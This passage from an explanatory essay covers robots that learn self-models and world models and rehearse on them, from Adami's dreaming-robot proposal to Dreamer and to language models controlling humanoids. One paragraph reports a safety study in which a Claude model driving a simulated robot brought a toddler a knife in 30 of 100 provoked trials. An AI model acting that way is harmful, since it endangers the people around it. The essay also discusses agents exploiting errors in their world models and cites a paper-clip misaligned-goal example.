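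The robot still depended on a self-model, because its map came from a simulation of its intact body. Adami's article is partly unclear about this. It mentions a "simulated lifetime" near the start, but later describes each robot performing thousands of motions while the researchers recorded the results, which sounds like physical practice. The timing had changed since 2006. Adami's dreaming robot rehearses the night after it gets stuck, whereas this one rehearses before anything has gone wrong. Cully and colleagues also related the motionless period in which their software built the map to findings that sleep makes people more creative.

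Rehearsal makes recovery fast, but the map contains only gaits that were worth keeping for an intact robot. If a two-legged shuffle is the best gait for a badly damaged robot but a poor one for an intact robot, the software may have discarded it before the injury. The map also predicts only speed. A robot that has worked out its new shape can calculate whether it could still climb a step, whereas a robot relying on the map would have to try it to find out.

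### Letting evolution build the brain

Adami doubted that the method could extend to general planning in uncertain surroundings, because its inventors had designed the algorithm by hand, while the one in our brains came from millions of years of evolution. Decades of design had not produced a robot that behaved as quickly and intuitively as even the smallest rodents. He concluded that engineers should perhaps stop trying to design brains and "let evolution create for us what we do not understand". He added that the algorithm behind the map was itself evolutionary.

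The failure of hand-designed brains is a fair reason to try another method, but it does not show that the method has to be evolution. Engineers did not write the knowledge in today's most capable AI systems by hand either. They trained large neural networks, mostly by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each connection slightly to reduce the network's errors. Evolution has to find such changes by trying random ones, which takes a lot of computation. In the block-catching experiment, one run tested a million brains of 16 nodes on 80 blocks each, and fewer than one Markov run in ten produced a perfect agent. Adami was right that people would not design the knowledge themselves, but so far gradient descent has worked at scale and evolution, the method he preferred, has not.

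Others still make the case for evolution. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) argues that nature produced the human brain without a designer, gradient descent or an objective function (a score for the system to maximise), and that evolution is just as creative in computers. Adami's experiment does not quite fit this argument, because his agents were scored on how many correct decisions they made about blocks. An experimenter who evolves a brain for a purpose has to choose what counts as success, just as one who trains a network does.

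Adami later developed his programme in a column for the journal *Artificial Life*. *Curriculum Vitae* (Adami, 2025) lists four instalments, starting with a history of AI research in 2021 and a discussion of how to build artificial brains in 2022. The aim is to evolve brains, put them on mobile robots and eventually produce sentient machines. In the 2023 instalment, "The Elements of Intelligence", he names five elements: categorization, memory, prediction, learning and representation. All five help an organism reduce its uncertainty about the world and use what it has learned to survive and reproduce. In 2015 Adami had treated prediction almost as a definition of intelligence, but here it is only one of the elements. He again uses *R* to measure representation.

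This account is better than the one from 2015, because the eclipse program would do well on one element and badly on most of the others. Offline rehearsal is not a separate element, but a robot that dreamed in Adami's sense would need at least memory, prediction and representation. The fourth instalment, "How Brains Perceive the World", followed in 2024 and is the latest on the list from July 2025. The list also includes a 2022 article in which Hintze and Adami compared evolved networks with networks trained by backpropagation, the usual way of calculating the changes for gradient descent. They found that information took more focused paths through the evolved networks. That could make evolved brains easier to analyse, but it does not make them more capable.

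### "We are going to be their teachers"

In March 2015, Adami spoke at a meeting of the American Physical Society. *Breeding a Better Robot* (Palus, 2015) reported his view that robots might become clever but never more intelligent than humans. "We are going to be their teachers," he said, as we are for our children. He had already evolved a brain for a simple robot that could stay inside a circle. He expected more advanced robots to be infants when people switched them on, and thought it might take 10 or 15 years before they were "worth taking seriously". In the abstract of his talk, *The Evolutionary Path Towards Sentient Robots*, Adami argued that one reason not to fear them was that their brains would develop at the same speed as people's.

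The comparison with children weakens Adami's argument, because children often surpass their teachers. A teacher limits a pupil only if the pupil can learn from nothing else, and Adami's robots were supposed to learn about the world by interacting with it. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so nobody could have taught them those proofs. This shows that having human teachers does not keep a machine at the human level, although these systems are not better than people at everything and are not the evolved robots Adami had in mind.

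The claim about speed was already doubtful in 2015. The six-legged robot took roughly eight seconds for each physical trial. At that pace, testing the 40 million gaits behind its map would have taken ten years of nonstop walking, or five if the press material's figure of 20 million is right. The computer took two weeks. Software can also be copied. Palus describes how Adami transplants the best evolved brain onto real robots, and he could do the same with a brain that had already finished its education, so only the first robot would have to spend 15 years growing up.

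A slow childhood would not make a robot safe either. At the same meeting, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a machine told only to make paper clips might use up the planet to do it. He was worried about the goals people give machines, and a machine that took 15 years to become capable could still pursue a badly chosen one.

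## Have machines since gained from imagining what they will do?

In 2007, Bongard ran the closest test of Adami's day-and-night proposal, using a simulated robot on simulated terrain. The four-wheeled robot drove slowly across flat ground studded with boulders and recorded how far it tilted. From that record the software built a model of the ground, then drove a copy of the robot across the model to find how fast it could go without tipping over. The software thus rehearsed on a world model, but the robot's body was known in advance.

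The model of the ground had only two adjustable settings, the number of boulders (from 1 to 200) and their radius (from 5 to 45 centimetres). The software scattered the boulders at random. A very simple evolutionary algorithm changed one of the two settings, drove the virtual robot across the resulting terrain, and kept the change if the tilt record came closer to the original one. To compare the records, Bongard measured how long the robot spent at each combination of sideways and forward tilt, and compared those times. On ground with few boulders the robot stayed mostly level, and on crowded ground it spent time in many positions. Comparing the records moment by moment did not work, because differences between them did not match differences between the terrains.

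The hidden terrain had 100 boulders with a radius of 25 centimetres. Over 30 runs, the search settled on the right radius but rarely on the right number. Bongard then took two of the resulting models at random and tried speeds from 5 to 20 wheel revolutions per second. The robot began to tip over at 9 in both models and on the hidden terrain. This was a long extrapolation, because the wheels had turned at only about half a revolution per second while the robot was gathering its data. Two deliberately wrong models did badly, with the robot beginning to tip over at 13 in one with a single small boulder and at 5, the lowest speed he tried, in one with 200 of the largest boulders.

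A model with the wrong number of boulders could still give the right speed. This was because the search had selected it for tilting the robot about as much as the real ground did, and tilt strongly affects whether a robot tips over. It was useless for planning a path because it did not represent where any boulder was. Bongard concluded that a robot might do better with several rough models, each suited to one kind of question, than with one perfect model.

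The result is encouraging but easy to overrate. The hidden terrain and the models ran in the same physics simulator, with the same virtual robot, so there was no reality gap. Bongard tested only two models on one terrain. The robot learned a speed limit, which is a smaller achievement than finding a way past an obstacle that had stopped it.

### Self-models learned by neural networks

Hod Lipson moved to Columbia University, where his laboratory kept building self-models but used neural networks instead of the evolutionary search and the ready-made simulator. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) describes a robot arm with four joints. The arm moved at random through about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each, and after less than 35 hours of training its self-model matched the real arm to within about 4 centimetres.

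The arm then picked up objects and dropped them in a container. It succeeded every time if it could correct its position between steps, and 44 percent of the time if it had to rely on the self-model throughout. An error of 4 centimetres evidently matters much less when the arm can correct it along the way. When the researchers replaced one part with a deformed one, the robot detected the change, retrained its self-model and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

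The laboratory's next arm, from 2022, learned what space its body fills. It moved for three hours inside a ring of five cameras, after which its self-model was accurate to about 1 percent of the workspace, according to Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022). When the researchers displayed the model, they saw a flickering cloud that followed the arm. A cloud is enough for avoiding collisions, but as *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) points out, it does not directly give the position of a particular link. This arm also had only four joints. Rao (2022), in *A self-aware robot taught itself how to use its body*, reported that the team was working on a robot with twelve.

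*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) describes a method that uses one ordinary camera instead of five calibrated depth cameras, so the robot depends less on outside equipment. A network takes the joint angles and a point in space, and estimates whether the arm occupies that point. The software combines many such estimates into a predicted silhouette, compares it with the camera image, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The team collected 12,000 small images per robot and kept 2,000 for testing. The model takes up 333 kilobytes. To reach a target, the software adjusts the joint angles in the model until the predicted hand is in the right place, then moves the arm.

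Hu and colleagues also fitted a bent link to one arm and retrained the model on new images, after which its predictions matched the arm again. The Cornell software could not have represented this kind of damage, but the network can because it can mark any point in space as filled. However, it needs far more data than the Cornell robot's 16 movements. It also does not model physics, so unlike the Cornell self-model, it could not predict whether a sequence of movements would carry a robot forward.

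The same limit applies to the most complex of these robots, a humanoid with 29 joints. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had it work out which of two bodies in a camera image was its own, a problem the arms never faced. Nobody labelled the images. The training relied on the robot's joint readings matching one of the bodies in a picture taken at the same moment, but probably matching nothing in a picture taken at another time. The software picked the right body in 99.7 percent of test images when the other body was a person, and in 99.5 percent of simulated images when the other body was an identical robot.

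The robot then learned a self-model from the outlines it had picked, so the model's accuracy depended on those picks. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled one outline in ten, the overlap between the predicted and the actual body fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, but with half of them wrong it fell to 0.11. Using the self-model, the robot reached a night-light in 44 of 50 attempts, and in 10 of 14 when it had to put its arm through a hole in a board. The standard was lenient, since an attempt succeeded if the centre of the hand came within 10 centimetres of the light. For whole-body movements the team had to hold the robot up, because its self-model did not account for balance.

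All four machines learned self-models through neural network training rather than evolution. They use these models to simulate and plan their movements before moving, but none learned a world model. Hu and colleagues, for example, gave the software the position and size of every obstacle.

Whether a damaged robot should rebuild its self-model depends on the damage. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes self-modelling as needing a lot of data but able to cope with very large changes. Methods that adapt the controller directly often rely on the damaged robot still behaving somewhat like the simulated intact one, as the six-legged robot's map of gaits did. Some recent work has returned to explicit descriptions that a person can read. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026), for instance, presents a method that learns the axes around which the joints move.

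### Practising on predicted experience

Adami's robot was to learn a model of its surroundings and then practise on it. The best-known methods that do this belong to a family called Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and others. The idea is older than Adami's essay, since Hafner's papers trace it to Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1991. A Dreamer agent has three neural networks. The world model predicts what will follow from an action, the critic estimates how much reward can be expected from a given situation, and the actor chooses what to do. Reward is a score, such as a point for each object the robot grasps. Training goes round in a loop:

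1. The actor controls the robot, and the software stores the sensor readings, actions and rewards.
2. The software trains the world model on these records. The model compresses each moment, including any camera image, into a short code, and learns to predict the next code and the reward from the present code and the action.
3. Starting from a recorded moment, the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, the actor chooses again, and so on for about 16 steps. The robot carries out none of this.
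4. The critic learns to predict the total reward of such sequences, and the actor learns to favour actions that turn out better than the critic expected.
5. The improved actor returns to the real task, and its new records improve the world model.

Sixteen steps are often too few to reach the reward, so the method combines the imagined rewards with the critic's guess about what comes later. The value of step *t* is

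*V*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γ*[(1 − *λ*) *v*(*s*ₜ₊₁) + *λV*ₜ₊₁],

where *r*ₜ is the predicted reward, *v*(*s*ₜ₊₁) the critic's estimate for the next situation, and *V*ₜ₊₁ the value calculated from the rest of the imagined sequence. At the end of the sequence, *V* is simply the critic's estimate. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how far to trust the sequence over the critic, and *γ*, just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

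This example uses the robot at the ledge, with *λ* at 0.5 and *γ* left out. The robot imagines lifting its foot 10 centimetres, which brings no reward and leads to a position that the critic values at 1. In the next imagined step it gets onto the ledge, receives a reward of 1, and ends in a position valued at 2, so that step has a value of 1 + 2 = 3. The value of the lift is then 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If the critic's estimate for the starting position was only 1, training makes the lift more likely.

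*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this background planning. Once trained, the actor chooses each action without simulating anything first. In this respect, a Dreamer agent is more like Adami's robot, which wakes up with something to try, than like a robot that simulates its options before every step. All three networks learn by gradient descent, not by evolution.

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) used the method to train four physical robots without a simulator. One, a four-legged machine with twelve motors, started on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, could stand about 20 minutes later, and walked after an hour. The researchers then repeatedly knocked it over with a pole, and within 10 minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. In the same hour, a standard method without a world model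 learned only to roll over. The published curve for the walking robot comes from a single run, but a robot arm gave a similar result. Within 8 hours it was moving 2.5 balls a minute from one bin to another, while two methods without a world model learned only to pick a ball up and drop it back in the same bin.

This is the best physical evidence that practice on a learned world model helps a robot. The legged robot needed much more experience than the Cornell robot did, because it had to learn from its own movements much of what the Cornell group's simulator supplied. It received new motor commands 20 times a second, or about 72,000 in the hour. One part of the software trained the networks while another controlled the robot, so the rehearsal went on while the robot moved.

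The next version, DreamerV3, showed that the method could work without being adjusted for each problem. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including video games and simulated robots, and beat specialised methods on many of them. *Nature* published the work in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples or a series of easier lessons. According to Scientific American (2025), it needed about nine days of continuous play to find one, while an expert player takes 20 to 30 minutes.

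Dreamer 4 comes closest to separating experience from rehearsal. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play and did not let it play the game until training was over. It then found diamonds in about seven of 1,000 one-hour games (0.7 percent) and made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before a diamond, in 29 percent.

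To see what rehearsal contributed, the team compared this agent with a version that had the same world model but only imitated the recorded players. Practice inside the model made the agent faster and more successful, and its advantage over agents that only imitated was larger at the harder stages. This is good evidence for offline rehearsal, though it comes from a game and the agent learned from people's experience rather than its own. The team also trained the world model on robot videos. People could then steer an imagined robot to flip a bowl or move a towel, but no physical robot learned from it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still uses the 2022 robots as its example of this kind of world model in the physical world.

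### When the model is wrong

Practising on a model can mislead a robot, because the search favours whatever the model scores highly, including its mistakes. Suppose a robot has 100 possible gaits that all really go at 0.2 metres per second, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest predicted speed will be about 0.45. If the software searches 10,000 gaits, it will be nearly 0.6. So if the model is unreliable, more rehearsal raises the predicted speed without making the robot any faster.

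The Dreamer researchers take several precautions against this. Wu and colleagues do not let the actor's training change the world model, since this would lead to "incorrect and overly optimistic model predictions". Otherwise, training could raise the predicted reward by changing the prediction instead of the behaviour. In Dreamer 4, half of the training data is successful play. The researchers do not train the world model's predictions on this half, so that it does not learn to predict success too often. They also penalise the actor for straying far from what the recorded players did, because the model has little data on other behaviour and is more likely to predict its results wrongly.

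A person tested Dreamer 4's world model by playing inside it as if it were the game. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. After the player had placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to add a large structure that nobody had built. An agent practising in that model might learn to place a few blocks and wait for the rest to appear. Dreamer 4 avoids this problem, but it keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and the objects a player carries sometimes change.

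A robot that returns to the real task has a further protection, because it can record its failures and use them to correct its model. Dreamer 4 could not do this during training, but Adami's robot could, as long as it survived those failures.

### Robots that do well without an explicit self-model

The strongest robot results of late 2026 come from systems that neither learn a self-model from their own movements nor practise on a world model like Dreamer's. One common method is imitation, in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a neural network learns to do the same. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only vision.

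General language models have done even better. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they held the top two places in a ranking of robot controllers, ahead of every system designed to control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated version of the 29-joint humanoid that Chen and colleagues used. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested on ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, including every one that involved playing a toy piano, using an abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor. All the models could walk the robot to a goal, but they were much worse at handling loose objects. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, five dishes ended up in the rack,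 and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Results on a physical robot are lower but rising fast. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位, reports a test in which the robotics company XDOF gave a two-armed robot 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for its predecessor two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

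These results count against Adami's claim that planning hinges on a model of the world inside the robot, if that means a separate model that the robot builds and runs. They count less against a looser version of the claim, because a language model may predict the results of actions somewhere in its network, and success rates alone don't show whether it does. Engineers may also have supplied the missing self-model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller. Engineers often train such controllers in a simulation of the robot's body.

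Failures in simulation suggest that robots would benefit from better models of their bodies and surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always acted well in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers had designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the gap between the two versions shows that a model that knows what to do can still fail to do it when controlling a robot.

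Another simulated test withheld information from a language model piece by piece. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that a model not told the shape of its gripper repeatedly struggled with how to position its hand. Without feedback on how far its movements had missed, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, and it needed more than twice as many decisions. Without a record of its earlier actions, it put a block into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four, and in the other two it kept repeating the same failed movement. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the Cornell experiment.

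Some researchers are now adding self-models to language models. Le Fil Robotique's *Connaître son corps* (2026) describes KnowBody, software that works with an existing model of language and images without retraining it. KnowBody builds a partial model of the robot's body from one movement unrelated to any task, uses that model to choose actions, and revises it as the robot gains experience.
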